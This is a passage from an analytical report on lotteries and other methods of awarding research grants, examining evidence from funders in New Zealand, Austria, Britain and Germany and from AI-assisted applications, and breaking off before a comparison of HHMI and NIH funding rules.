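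Their evidence is that the scores bunched together just as scientists adopted AI, but the timing doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Applications also rose in the same period. Between 2022 and 2025 they increased by an average of 57% across 12 funders, and by 142% for the Marie Curie fellowships, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'* (2026). If the number of fellowships stayed the same, that 142% increase would cut an applicant's chances to about two-fifths of what they had been.

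Compressed scores make proposals harder to rank, but they also make it harder to screen out weak ones before a partial lottery. If 95 of the 100 proposals in the earlier example passed, including all ten novel ones, a draw for 20 grants would fund about 2.1 of the ten. That is better than the 0.5 under ranking, but the draw would include nearly every proposal, sound or not.

AI may also change which ideas scientists submit. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) covers about 5,700 confidential submissions from two American universities to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), including rejected ones, and 131,000 public awards. Times Higher Education reported on the analysis in August 2026 in *AI helped researchers win NIH grants. Will science suffer?*

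Qian and colleagues estimated AI use by comparing the wording of each abstract with that of abstracts from 2021 and of versions of those abstracts rewritten by a language model. They measured distinctiveness by how much an abstract's meaning differed from that of projects the same agency had funded the year before. They also compared proposals by the same scientist, so lasting differences between scientists in talent or style could not explain the results.

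Proposals with more signs of AI use were more similar to what the agency had recently funded. Among awards, high AI use was associated with distinctiveness about five percentile points lower than low use at NSF and four points lower at NIH. At NIH, proposals with high AI use also had a chance of funding about four percentage points higher than those with low use, as Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) reports. At NSF, AI use was not significantly associated with success. NIH awards with more AI use also led to about 5% more papers in their first year or two, but not to significantly more highly cited ones.

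The Times Higher Education headline *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) is a causal claim, but Qian and colleagues say plainly that they found only associations. Scientists might, for example, use AI more for routine proposals and write the adventurous ones by hand. They did rule out the simplest alternative, that AI just makes everyone's prose sound alike, because having a model rewrite the 2021 abstracts barely changed how distinctive the abstracts measured. If AI does pull proposals toward last year's winners, fewer novel ones will reach any panel, and a lottery can't correct for this because it draws only from the proposals scientists submit.

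## Lotteries run by public funders in New Zealand, Switzerland, Austria and Britain

In 2013 the Health Research Council of New Zealand became the first major government funder to choose research projects by lottery. It uses the lottery for its Explorer Grants, which support early ideas that could transform a field of health research but lack the data that the council's other schemes require. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* describes the procedure and reports the council's survey of applicants. Each grant pays NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years, and the scheme accounts for 2% of the council's annual spending.

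Applicants send in six pages without their names. Three panel members each vote yes or no on whether the idea is potentially transformative (the next step in existing research does not count) and whether the plan is viable. An application needs two yes votes to enter the pool. Staff then give every application in the pool a random number in an Excel spreadsheet and fund them from the smallest number up until the money runs out.

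The panels rejected far more applications than the draw did. Of the 394 applications the council received between 2013 and 2019, the panels turned down 308. Another 30 lost the draw and 56 won. In 2016 and 2018 nobody lost the draw, because there was enough money for every application that had passed. The panels' criteria favour unfamiliar work, but these figures cannot show how many of the 308 were wrongly rejected.

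### What New Zealand's applicants thought

The council surveyed its applicants in 2018 and 2019, and 126 of 325 replied. Of these, 63% thought a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. For other kinds of grant, 40% supported using a lottery and 37% opposed it. Ten respondents suggested funding outstanding applications directly and drawing lots among the rest, which is the bypass design.

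Among applicants from 2013 to 2018 who replied to the survey, 78% of winners accepted the lottery, compared with 44% of those the panel had declined. Winners were more likely to reply (61% against 24%), which makes the lottery look more popular than it was. The 2019 applicants are a better guide because they answered before they knew their results. Subtracting the earlier group's answers from the totals shows that 37 of these 50 people (74%) accepted the lottery for Explorer Grants, and 25 (50%) for other grants. Even so, researchers who strongly object to lotteries may never have applied.

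Only 16% of respondents said they had spent less time on their applications because of the draw, and 75% said it made no difference, although supporters expect lotteries to save applicants time. The median application took ten days. Applicants still have to convince a panel before the draw, so they have little reason to write a worse proposal.

### What winning the money did

Because the New Zealand scheme draws winners at random, it also serves as a randomized trial of how a grant affects a researcher. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers from the scheme for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) of 0.67 to 1.39. The ratio for citations was 1.06 (0.79 to 1.43).

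These intervals are so wide that winning may have cut a researcher's publications by a third, raised them by nearly two-fifths, or had no effect. In a news item from Oxford's Health Economics Research Centre (HERC), Philip Clarke, a co-author of the paper, calls the results inconclusive and the study a proof of concept.

The trial measures the effect of receiving a grant. Winners and losers had all passed the same panels, so on average their proposals should have been equally good and equally novel. If the winners had gone on to publish twice as much, that would have shown that grants are useful, but not whether a lottery picks better or newer work than a panel does.

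To learn that, the council would need to compare the draw with another way of choosing. Panel members could rank the pool before the draw and set the ranking aside. Years later, someone could compare the winners the panel would have chosen with those it would have passed over. To find false rejections, the council would also have to include in the draw some applications that the panel had declined.

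### Switzerland's small draws

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries far more sparingly. Under its interval rule, only eight applicants in the February 2020 fellowship competition would have entered a draw.

A draw this small can help only proposals that would otherwise narrowly miss funding. These may include proposals that reviewers marked down slightly for being unfamiliar. A proposal that every reviewer dislikes, as Capecchi's reviewers disliked his third project, will score too low to enter the draw.

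Small draws are also hard to learn from. It would take 11 rounds the size of the one in February 2020 to match the 88 researchers in the New Zealand trial, which was also too small to be conclusive. The Swiss draw is one of four case studies in *Research funder's handbook*, by Bendiscioli, Firpo and colleagues. In the foreword, Matthias Egger, then the foundation's president, and four other research officials write that a funding method's effects on research outcomes take several years to appear.

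### Austria's 1000 Ideas

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) launched 1000 Ideas in 2019 to support research too speculative for its ordinary project grants. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which the fund commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis, is the most detailed study of any of these lotteries. The scheme's grants last two years and are worth up to about €175,000. They cannot be used to pay doctoral students, whose careers a failed project could damage most. By 2025 the fund had made 107 awards from 1,135 applications, a success rate of 9%.

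Two members of the fund's Scientific Board score each anonymous proposal from 1 to 5 for its potential to transform a field and for the suitability of its approach. Proposals that average about 4 or more go to two members of an international jury. Jury members may also choose to read lower-scoring proposals, and the fund separately lists those on which the Board members' scores differed by more than two points. In one recent call, 50 to 60 of about 220 proposals made the top group.

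The jury then decides which proposals are worthy of funding and recommends some of them for immediate grants. In this bypass lottery, the Board uses sealed letters to draw roughly half of all winners from the remaining worthy proposals. Winners never learn whether they were recommended by the jury or drawn by lot.

Jury and Board members told the evaluators that these proposals are hard to judge. Reviewers often found ideas from outside their own field more exciting but harder to assess, and were more critical of ideas close to their own work because they could see the limits. Reviewers who know a field well may therefore judge new ideas in it more harshly, even when they have no prejudice against novelty.

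Some of the funded ideas worked. In one project, switching off the gene for a receptor in mice raised their survival of cerebral malaria from 0% to 100%. Another detected the effect of the Earth's rotation on entangled photons, which are particles of light with linked properties. Of the projects in the four countries, these come closest to being new work that proved correct. But the accounts come from the researchers' own final reports and from interviews, and the projects count in favour of the lottery only if they were chosen by lot, which is unclear.

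Of the 56 awardees who answered a question about failure, such as a major hypothesis that the data did not support, 12 (21%) reported one, 19 did not, and 25 were still at work. Among completed projects, the failure rate was 39%. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* puts the figure at around a quarter of awardees, but that counts every unfinished project as one that has not failed. Backing uncertain ideas and backing bad ones would both be expected to produce a high failure rate, so the rate can't show which the fund is doing. Nearly two-thirds of the awardees to whom the question applied said their projects had produced valuable insights even where the original hypothesis did not hold up.

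The scheme seems to draw out ideas that scientists had never submitted more than it rescues ideas that other panels had rejected. Half of the awardees already had their idea but had never sought money for it, 48% thought of it because of the call, and only 2% had applied elsewhere and failed. 56% said the project would not have gone ahead without the grant, and another 30% were unsure. If they are right, this may help to explain the New Zealand result, because a small grant could change which papers a researcher writes without changing how many.

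There is less reason to think the lottery encouraged people to submit these ideas. Only 60% of awardees and 48% of unfunded applicants knew about it when they applied, and few said it had affected their decision. The lottery may save some effort when people reapply, since 41% of those who lost the draw and applied again submitted the same proposal with superficial changes or none.

The fund bars applicants from resubmitting a proposal in the next call unless it reached the worthy pool. Of the unfunded applicants, 37% said they would drop the idea. Another 31% said they would look for money elsewhere, some of them after making the idea smaller or less risky. Wrongly rejecting a proposal can therefore end a line of research before anyone has tested it.

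The evaluation's main evidence that the small grants lead to further work is follow-on funding, but estimates of it vary widely. A reporting database shows €47.5 million in later grants linked to the scheme, almost three times the €16.3 million the fund had spent. In the survey, 12 awardees reported a total of €6.2 million. Vingre and colleagues suspect that the database includes large collaborative grants only partly connected to the original project. Later grants show that other reviewers found the work promising, but they don't show that it was right.

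### Can a fair draw favour novelty?

Vingre writes that under the lottery, applicants' past citations mattered less to what the fund supported and signs of novelty mattered more. The evidence comes from statistical models that relate success to five measures of the papers applicants had published before applying. One measure, interdisciplinarity, is the range of fields those papers cite. Disruption is the extent to which later papers cite them instead of the work they built on, and semantic novelty is how far their text differs from that of earlier work.

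The table shows by how many percentage points an applicant's chance of a grant changed when each measure was one standard deviation higher. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Measure of earlier papers | Proposals outside the draw | Proposals in the draw |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | −0.2 (0.9) | −15.8 (6.6) |
| Interdisciplinarity | −2.0 (0.9) | +10.5 (5.1) |
| Disruption | −0.4 (2.0) | +52.6 (27.6) |
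| Semantic novelty | −2.0 (1.1) | +3.3 (8.7) |
| Citations in policy documents | −38.0 (14.6) | −30.9 (57.0) |

If the draw gives everyone the same odds, every true value in the right-hand column should be zero. If half the pool wins, for example, a famous applicant and an obscure one with strange interests each have a 50% chance. Novelty cannot raise an applicant's odds in a fair draw, and citations cannot lower them, as they would if the effect in the first row were real.

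Luck is the most likely explanation. Only about ten people won by lot in each call, and with so few winners, they can easily differ from the losers in some respect. If the odds varied between calls, pooling the calls could also have distorted the figures. Some of the figures are too large to take literally, since an average chance of 9% cannot fall by 38 points. Vingre and colleagues describe these results as indicative, because so few proposals reached the draw.

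The left-hand column is more informative. Past citations made no difference there, as expected if the reviewers did not know who the applicants were. But applicants with more interdisciplinary records did slightly worse, by 2 points per standard deviation. So reviewers may have mildly penalised novelty even though the fund had told them to look for radical ideas. A draw would reduce such a penalty, but only for applicants who had reached the pool.

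A weakness of that reading is that all five measures describe applicants' earlier publications, not their proposals. Applicants' descriptions of their proposals suggest the reverse. Of those whom the jury funded outright, 57% strongly agreed that their idea was risky and had a significant chance of failure, compared with 46% of those who entered the draw and 40% of those who did not reach it. On this evidence, the jury favoured risky ideas, and a draw among its second choices would have made the portfolio slightly safer. But the groups are small (30 people in the first and 39 in the second), and applicants answered after the funding decisions, by which time they could have changed their minds about how risky their ideas were.

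The evaluation also found that citations varied more among researchers in 1000 Ideas than among those with the fund's ordinary project grants (an adjusted standard deviation of 3.01 against 2.45). Vingre and colleagues attribute this to the scheme, since the corresponding difference among unfunded applicants was not statistically significant. But that difference was about four-fifths as large (2.97 against 2.52), so most of the gap probably reflects the kind of researcher who applies to 1000 Ideas. A wide spread of citations also does not show that any of the findings were right.

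The funding's effect on the range of fields winners drew on looks more solid. In the years after the decision, that range grew by about a sixth of a standard deviation in winners' papers relative to those of unsuccessful applicants. Vingre and colleagues found no clear change in overall citations, disruption or semantic novelty. The jury had chosen about half of these winners, so the comparison lacks the protection against bias that randomization would give. Comparing only applicants who won or lost the draw would fix that, but there are too few of them so far.

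Comparing 1000 Ideas with ordinary grants cannot isolate the effect of the lottery, because the fund also hides applicants' names, asks for radical ideas, accepts a seven-page proposal, pays smaller sums and tells applicants that they may fail. Any of these could change who applies and who wins. Anonymity was acceptable for the scheme to 97% of awardees and 85% of unfunded applicants, while the lottery was acceptable to 81% and 57%. In a small country, reviewers can sometimes identify applicants anyway. One reviewer had tried twice to guess who was behind a proposal and had been right once.

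Vingre and colleagues recommend keeping the draw, though they think the case for it would weaken if the fund could afford to support 30–40% of applications and about that many were good enough. The FWF responded that, budget permitting, it would continue the scheme and keep the option of a draw. It also promised to set in advance the conditions for using one and to report on them afterwards.

### Britain's larger pool of applicants

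The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, began awarding its Small Research Grants by lottery in 2022. The grants pay up to £10,000 over two years. Every application that the assessors judge good enough enters the draw. The scheme had far more applicants than grants, so the Academy wanted to reduce the assessors' work. It also wanted to leave less room for unconscious bias.

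Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, found that about 500 additional people applied each year after the British Academy switched the scheme to partial randomisation. They compared it with the academy's postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships before and after the switch, to allow for trends that affected all three. The number of applicants rose in every group they examined, and disproportionately among Asian and British Asian applicants.

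Davies and Ingram's *Sceptics and champions* cites the academy's interim figures for its first two lottery rounds. Applications rose by 32%, and candidates from ethnic minorities made up 27% of winners, compared with 18% under the old system. More winners came from Scotland and Northern Ireland, and many were receiving their first grant from the scheme. The academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants had become more accepting of the result, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

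As in Austria, the draw itself cannot have favoured anyone. If minority candidates win a larger share of the grants, more of them must be applying or passing the threshold, or the assessors' old rankings had put them at a disadvantage. Only the last would show that the panel had been biased, and the interim figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

With the same number of grants, 32% more applications would reduce each applicant's chance by about a quarter. In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%. According to an earlier review mentioned by Davies and Ingram, applications also rose at three other funders after they introduced lotteries. Researchers reportedly thought their chances had improved, though this would be untrue if enough of them applied.

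A single draw can also produce an uneven result by chance. The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), another British public funder, has used a partial lottery in its Pushing the Frontiers scheme. NERC (2025) found that awards in this scheme and its predecessors were biased against women, disabled people and people from ethnic minorities. The lottery scheme seemed slightly less biased than the older ones, but the difference depended heavily on how the draw had turned out.

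Staff at the University of Leeds used a draw in 2023 to share out money for improving research culture. They planned to run the draw again if the result favoured a privileged group. A rerun would have protected diversity, but applicants would no longer have had equal odds. Of 26 new applications, 14 failed the quality test, six won outright, and the other six entered a draw for the one remaining grant.

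Davies and Ingram collected comments from the people involved at Leeds. Three of the 12 applicants who replied said that the element of chance had put them off, the opposite of what happened at the British Academy. One reviewer knew that each extra application in the draw would reduce the chances of the others. A reviewer could therefore help a favourite by failing its competitors, although this one reported no change in behaviour. Some reviewers also found a yes or no too crude to express their views.

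None of the British results so far concern the research itself. Thomas and colleagues suggest that a larger pool of applicants could broaden the range of ideas, but they counted applicants and did not measure how novel the proposals were. The British Academy has extended its trial to 2028 to analyse longer-term research outcomes, according to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2025). Barnett and Clarke, who worked on the New Zealand trial, are analysing the results.

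They will have far more people to study this time, since a single round now produces more than twice as many winners as there were researchers in the whole New Zealand trial. But £10,000 is a small sum even in the humanities, and its effect on a career may be hard to detect in a sample of any size. Comparing winners with losers will again measure the effect of the money. To find out whether the draw funded good work that the old system would have missed, the academy would also need a record of which applications its assessors would have chosen.

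## Lotteries run by German foundations

From 2017 to 2021, the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme chose some winners by jury and others by lot from the same pool of applications. This comes closer to testing the lottery itself than the New Zealand trial, which could measure only how a grant affects the person who wins it. Another German funder, the Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, has drawn lots before any reviewer read a proposal.

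### How "Experiment!" chose its projects

The Volkswagen Foundation launched Experiment! in late 2012 to fund daring ideas in the natural sciences, the life sciences and engineering. Winners received up to €120,000 for up to 18 months, and the foundation accepted failure as an outcome. Röbbecke and Simon (2023), in *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren*, describe the procedure and report on the accompanying research that the foundation commissioned from them. Applicants sent an anonymous three-page description of their idea and their own one-page assessment of it. The idea had to be entirely new, so the foundation did not want preliminary work.

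Staff made the first and largest cut, reducing each round's applications to a shortlist. The shortlist had 80 to 120 applications according to Knoke's article for the foundation, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, or 120 to 140 according to an earlier description by the foundation. Either way, staff turned down more than three-quarters of the ideas before any juror saw them. *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* (Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel, 2023) questions whether staff can do this reliably.

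The shortlist went to a jury of eight to ten scientists, chosen as generalists rather than specialists in any applicant's field. Two jurors assessed each proposal. The jury then met, rejected the unfundable proposals and picked 15 to 20 favourites. Each juror also had one "joker", similar to a golden ticket, to put forward a project on which the jury could not agree. Finally, staff drew about as many projects as the jury had picked from a lottery drum while the foundation's lawyer watched. The drum held every project the jury considered fundable, including the favourites already chosen.

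Until 2016 the jury chose all the winners. The pandemic pushed the 2020 round into 2021.

| Year | Selection | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | jury | 704 | 13 | 1.8% |
| 2014 | jury | 630 | 19 | 3.0% |
| 2015 | jury | 425 | 17 | 4.0% |
| 2016 | jury | 544 | 18 | 3.3% |
| 2017 | jury and lot | 594 | 29 | 4.9% |
| 2018 | jury and lot | 645 | 37 | 5.7% |
| 2019 | jury and lot | 685 | 33 | 4.8% |
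| 2021 | jury and lot | 824 | 18 | 2.2% |

From 2017 to 2019 the jury chose about as many projects as before, and the lottery roughly doubled the total. Most drawn projects were therefore ones that the jury thought good enough but would have turned down under the old budget. This only loosely meets the first part of the test for a remedy, since a jury with twice the money would have funded some of them too.

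The jurors also seem to have screened applications leniently. In an earlier article, Röbbecke and Simon (2020) report that the jury welcomed the lottery and tried to get as many applicants as possible into the draw.

### Two groups from one call

In Experiment!, the winners picked by the jury and those drawn by lot had answered the same call and passed review by the same staff and jury, and they received the same money for the same length of time. Comparisons between different programmes or years lack these controls, so they cannot isolate the effect of a lottery. The foundation did not tell winners how they had been chosen, so pride or embarrassment about it could not affect their work. If a jury can identify the best of the fundable ideas, the projects it picked should do better than those drawn by lot.

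The draw could pick projects the jury had already chosen, which complicates the comparison between the two groups. Suppose a pool of 50 fundable projects includes 17 jury favourites, and that 70% of the favourites and 50% of the others would lead to a publication. A draw of 17 from the whole pool would contain about six favourites and 11 others, and about 57% of the drawn projects would lead to a publication. Comparing the favourites with the drawn projects would then show a gap of about 13 percentage points, although the true gap between the favourites and the other projects is 20.

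If the drawn group includes the duplicates, it shows how a lottery among all fundable projects would have performed. Leaving them out would restore the full gap, but the drawn group would then show the quality of the projects that the jury passed over. In 2017 the jury chose 17 projects and the lottery 12, perhaps because five of 17 draws were duplicates. Knoke does not explain how the foundation counted duplicates when it compared the results.

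### Did quality fall?

Ulrike Bischler, who was responsible for the scheme at the foundation, says in Knoke's article that 60% of each group produced publications and that the groups did not differ in patent applications. She concludes that the foundation gained diversity and fairness without lowering quality. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, an account of her 2025 talk to funders interested in reforming research assessment, adds that the two groups also had very similar later funding and careers.

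These results are reassuring because they rule out a collapse, but they cannot show that the groups were equal. The foundation made 117 awards in the lottery years, so each group had at most about 58 projects. If 60% of the projects in each group published, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 18 points in the jury's favour to 18 points in the lottery's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between 60% and 50%, the foundation would need about 390 projects in each group, or more than 25 rounds of this size. Mutz and colleagues also think that 30 to 40 grants a year are probably too few for reliable statistics.

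The measure is crude as well. A paper that founds a new field counts the same as a short note on a method that half worked. In its impact review, VolkswagenStiftung (2023), the foundation reported that some grantees with uncertain results published early partial findings, or instead filed a patent or started a company. The foundation was more cautious than Bischler about quality. It left open how the lottery had affected quality because many results were still unpublished in June 2023 and it had not found a good way to score null results and useful failures, which the scheme had expressly allowed.

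A publication rate is least informative about the projects that matter most to a scheme like this, those that lead to breakthroughs. If one fundable idea in 50 leads to a breakthrough, a group of 58 will contain about one on average, and there is a 31% chance that it contains none. If the jury could double those odds, its group would contain about two. Four rounds would not be enough to tell these cases apart, even with a perfect way to recognise a breakthrough.

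Even if the groups were equal, expert judgement may have mattered earlier, when staff and jurors removed most of the applications. Mutz and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Austrian grants in which reviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.26 with later results among funded projects. The correlation rose to 0.49 when the analysts added statistical estimates of how the rejected projects would have done. The second figure depends on those estimates, but it suggests that comparing only funded projects hides much of a panel's skill.

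Nobody measured whether the drawn projects were more novel than the jury's favourites, or whether their findings proved right. The jury had instructions to look for bold ideas, so its favourites may well have been more unusual, as the applicants' own descriptions suggest for the Austrian scheme. Because the foundation received every idea in the same short, anonymous form, new readers could score those texts for novelty without knowing which had won, and specialists could check years later what became of the ideas. Mutz and colleagues recommend that funders first decide how to measure boldness and risk, which the foundation never did.

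They also propose tracking applicants at four points in time and comparing four groups: those the jury accepted, those it rejected, and the winners and losers of the draw. Comparing the winners and losers of the draw would show what the money achieved. The other two groups would show whether funding someone the jury likes has a different effect from funding someone at random. All applicants would have to agree, when applying, to supply data later, whether or not they were funded. The Volkswagen Foundation had planned from early on to compare the results and quality of the completed projects, and had warned that this would be hard because the grants differed so much in field and in the grant holders' seniority.

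A 2019 survey provides a little evidence about how risky the projects were. Of the 25 people from the 2017 round who responded, about a third said they had reached their goals and two-thirds said they had partly reached them. Almost none reported outright failure, even though the scheme was designed for ideas that might fail. The Austrian grantees reported failure far more often, but they answered a different question. Scientists who want another grant have reasons to describe a failure as a partial success, so the German answers don't prove that the ideas were safe.

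### Younger winners and more women

Women won one Experiment! award in six before 2017 and one in four afterward. Knoke presents this as a clear benefit of the lottery. Röbbecke and Simon's survey of grantees has the same pattern, with 8 women among 48 respondents from the earlier rounds and 19 among 75 from the later ones. With so few respondents, the difference of 9 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 23.

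The shift toward younger scientists is larger. Of the 48 earlier respondents, 14 said they were under 40, compared with 37 of the 75 later ones. The share who were professors hardly changed, going from about 40% to 39%.

The reasons a lottery would have had these effects are less clear. Jurors never saw an applicant's name, age or sex, before or after 2017, so they could not have marked women down for being women. They might have preferred topics or ways of writing that are more common among older men, and a draw would reduce the effect of that preference. Bischler attributes the effects to the lottery helping early-career scientists, more of whom are women. The pool of applicants may also have changed. Knoke reports that women's participation rose in the last rounds, but according to DORA, the applicants' profile stayed largely the same.

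Röbbecke and Simon compare the years before and after 2017, but the number of awards doubled in the year the lottery began. Funding more projects from the jury's own list might also have changed the mix of winners, even without a lottery. Comparing the jury's favourites with the drawn projects within the same rounds would be a better test, and the scheme was unusually well designed for it.

According to DORA, the draw also spread awards more evenly across subjects. In the jury's selection, large fields won roughly in proportion to their applications, and small fields came closer to doing so once the foundation added the lottery. A generalist jury may struggle to see the value of an idea from a field that none of its members knows, so the lottery could help unfamiliar work, although an idea from a small field is not necessarily new.

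### What the winners thought of it

Röbbecke and Simon wrote to 165 grantees from the 2013 to 2019 rounds, and 123 replied. Asked about lotteries in general, 77% agreed that they encourage people to propose risky research and 74% that they give such research a better chance. But 70% also saw a danger that lotteries would select weaker projects, and 53% thought that winning by lot might do less for a scientist's reputation. Knoke quotes higher approval on the two questions about risk (84% and 80%), but those figures match an early survey of 25 people.

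The survey had an excellent response rate of 75%, but it covered only winners. Röbbecke and Simon say that surveying rejected applicants would have been revealing, but organisational reasons and a lack of resources prevented it. About 5,000 applications had failed, and those applicants may have liked the lottery less than the winners did. In New Zealand, winners were far keener on the lottery than applicants the panel had declined. Of the 123 respondents to the German survey, 48 had won in the years when the jury chose every winner.

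In an interview, one senior life scientist said that applicants to other funders always build in a safe component, so their proposals don't quite describe what they want to do. Several people praised the short application for letting them avoid this, and 89% of those surveyed were very satisfied with how little work it took. If they are right, part of the scheme's value for novel work came from the three-page form rather than the draw.

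Some grantees missed getting feedback. One professor wanted to know how the project had won, to judge whether the idea could have won funding under normal conditions. Keeping this secret made the comparison between the groups cleaner, but it denied scientists one of the few honest opinions they might get about a new idea.

### A draw before review

The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education holds its lottery before peer review instead of after it. Its Freiraum programme funds new approaches to university teaching, with up to €400,000 per project and €50 million in total in 2024. More than 280,000 people at German universities and colleges are eligible. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, by Luebber and colleagues, covers the programme's first three years.

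In 2022 the foundation took proposals in order of arrival and closed its website once it had 600. The next year it switched to holding a lottery first, based on expressions of interest of at most 1,500 characters. In 2024 it received 6,033 of these, found 5,792 eligible and drew 500. The selected applicants had seven weeks to write a full proposal six times as long, and 461 did so. Two academics and a student reviewed each proposal, and the foundation funded 152.

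Women made up 40.8% of applicants in 2022 and about 45% in each of the two lottery years, a relative increase of about 10%. Their share of the awards rose from 38.0% to about 47%, a relative increase of about 23%. But the number of women who won fell from about 89 in 2022 to about 72 in 2024, because the total number of winners dropped from 234 to 152. With thousands more people in the competition, a woman who applied in 2024 had about a 3% chance of winning, compared with about a third for one who got her proposal in on time in 2022. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process 'improves women's success rates'* (2025) is therefore misleading.

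The study compares one year before the change with two years after it and, unlike the British Academy study, has no comparison programme to show what would have happened without the change. The baseline was also unusual, because a race to submit 600 proposals favours people who can set everything else aside to write, which is harder for anyone with small children or a heavy teaching load. Ending the race might have brought in more women regardless of what replaced it.

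A more welcoming application can explain only part of the change. Between 2022 and 2024, women's share of applicants rose by about 4 percentage points but their share of awards rose by about 9, so about 5 points of the increase arose after people had applied. In 2022 women did slightly worse in the later stages than their share of applications would predict, and in 2024 they did slightly better. A fair draw could cause that shift only by chance. The review had also changed, since in 2022 only one academic and one student had read each proposal.

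The statistics for the awards are also weaker than they look. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* uses one-sided tests, which count only an increase as evidence, and the results for awards are barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.047 and 0.043). Under the more usual two-sided test, the results for applications would still be significant, but those for awards would not.

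### The cost estimate

Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million, 68% less than the €13.13 million it would have cost if everyone had written a full proposal. They asked applicants and reviewers how many hours they had spent and valued each hour at €40. An expression of interest took about 11 hours, including collaborators' time, and a full proposal about 72. They then simulated each version of the competition 1,000 times, drawing hours at random from the survey answers.

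The size of the saving depends on how many people would have written a full proposal without the lottery. The estimate is based on a survey that asked applicants whether they would have, and their answers imply that roughly 4,000 of the 6,033 would. The question did not include the fact that fewer than one in 20 of them could win. If half as many had applied, the saving would shrink to about a third of the estimate. The answers may also be unrepresentative, because only 82 of the 461 people who wrote full proposals took part in the survey.

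The €13.13 million is also the cost of a hypothetical competition. The round that the lottery replaced accepted at most 600 proposals. At the same hourly figures, writing and reviewing those would have cost about €1.8 million, less than half as much as the lottery round, although this leaves out the time of anyone still writing when the website closed. An expression of interest takes less time to write than a full proposal, but 6,033 of them at 11 hours each take more work than 500 full proposals. A funder that wants the full saving needs to make the first form even shorter.

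Savings on research grants could be smaller. Luebber and colleagues point out that teaching grants are rare in Germany, so a conventional competition for them would attract unusually many applicants. Among applicants, 49.6% preferred the lottery-first scheme and 47.8% preferred a conventional one. Most liked the lighter workload, but only about a quarter expected the lottery to fund better projects. Reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected. Luebber and colleagues could not assess quality themselves because the foundation did not let them read the proposals. Teaching projects also do not usually produce scientific claims that could later prove right or wrong.

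Sören Krach, one of the study's authors, conceded to Times Higher Education that drawing 500 ideas from 5,000 may lose some great ones. His colleague Finn Luebber replied that there is hardly any evidence that other systems do better. Drawing lots first hurts the proposals that reviewers would rank highest and helps those they would rank somewhat lower. Suppose reviewers would always rank the 5,792 entries from 2024 in the same order. A conventional competition would fund the top 152. In the lottery-first scheme, each of those has only about one chance in 12 of reaching a reviewer. But reviewers then fund a third of what they read, so the proposal in 1,000th place, which would never win a conventional competition, also has about one chance in 12 of a grant. A brilliant idea that reviewers mark down a little for being strange could easily be in 1,000th place. One that they all dislike enough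 to put in the bottom half has almost no chance under either system.

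## Funding people instead of projects: Howard Hughes investigators and NIH grantees

A funder awarding a person-based grant chooses a researcher rather than a proposal, pays for several years of work and lets the researcher decide what to study and when to change course. Reviewers never see most of the ideas the money will support, so they cannot reject them for being unfamiliar. The best-known evidence that this produces bolder science is a comparison of biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similar biologists supported by NIH.

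### Why forgiving early failure encourages exploration

The three economists who made the comparison wanted to test a theory that one of them, Gustavo Manso, had developed in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, a worker chooses in each of two periods between a conventional method, whose odds of success are known, and a new one that will probably do worse at first but may turn out to be much better. The worker can learn whether the new method is better only by trying it.

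Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scientist has two grant terms and a known method that succeeds half the time. A new method has a 35% chance of being sound, in which case it always succeeds, and otherwise it always fails. If she tries the new method first, she can keep it if it works and return to the known method if it doesn't. Her chance of success is then 35% in the first term and 67.5% in the second (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5), for a total of 1.025 expected successes, compared with 1 from using the known method twice. Trying the new method first is slightly better for science, but it is also more likely to leave her with nothing to show after the first term.

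Whether she explores depends on the funder's rules. The table gives the expected number of successes that count in her favour.

| Funder's rule | Known method in both terms | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Both terms funded, every success counts | 1.00 | 1.025 |
| No second term after a failure | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Both terms funded, only a second-term success counts | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Both terms funded, no feedback after the first | 1.00 | 0.85 at most |

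If a failure ends the researcher's funding, she should stick to the known method. If the funder disregards the first term and judges her on the second, the new method is clearly better. She also needs feedback, because exploring is worthwhile only if she can abandon the new method when it fails and keep it when it works. If she can't tell whether it worked, the best she can do with the new method is to use it for one term and the known method for the other.

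The worker in Manso's model can also shirk. Unconditional funding would tolerate failure but give nobody a reason to work, so Manso recommends being lenient early and demanding later.

Other modellers give nearly the opposite advice. Nintil, the blog with the most detailed criticism of the HHMI comparison, describes a model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and stopping the unpromising ones early. That model treats the projects as a fixed pool. Nintil objects that scientists choose what to propose according to what they expect a funder to tolerate, so a funder known for stopping projects early would never see proposals for slow ones. *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (Azoulay and Greenblatt, 2025) cites a survey that gives this objection some support. In that survey of scientists supported by Fast Grants,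 a private scheme, 78% said they would change their research significantly if funders' demands did not constrain them.

### The rules at HHMI and NIH

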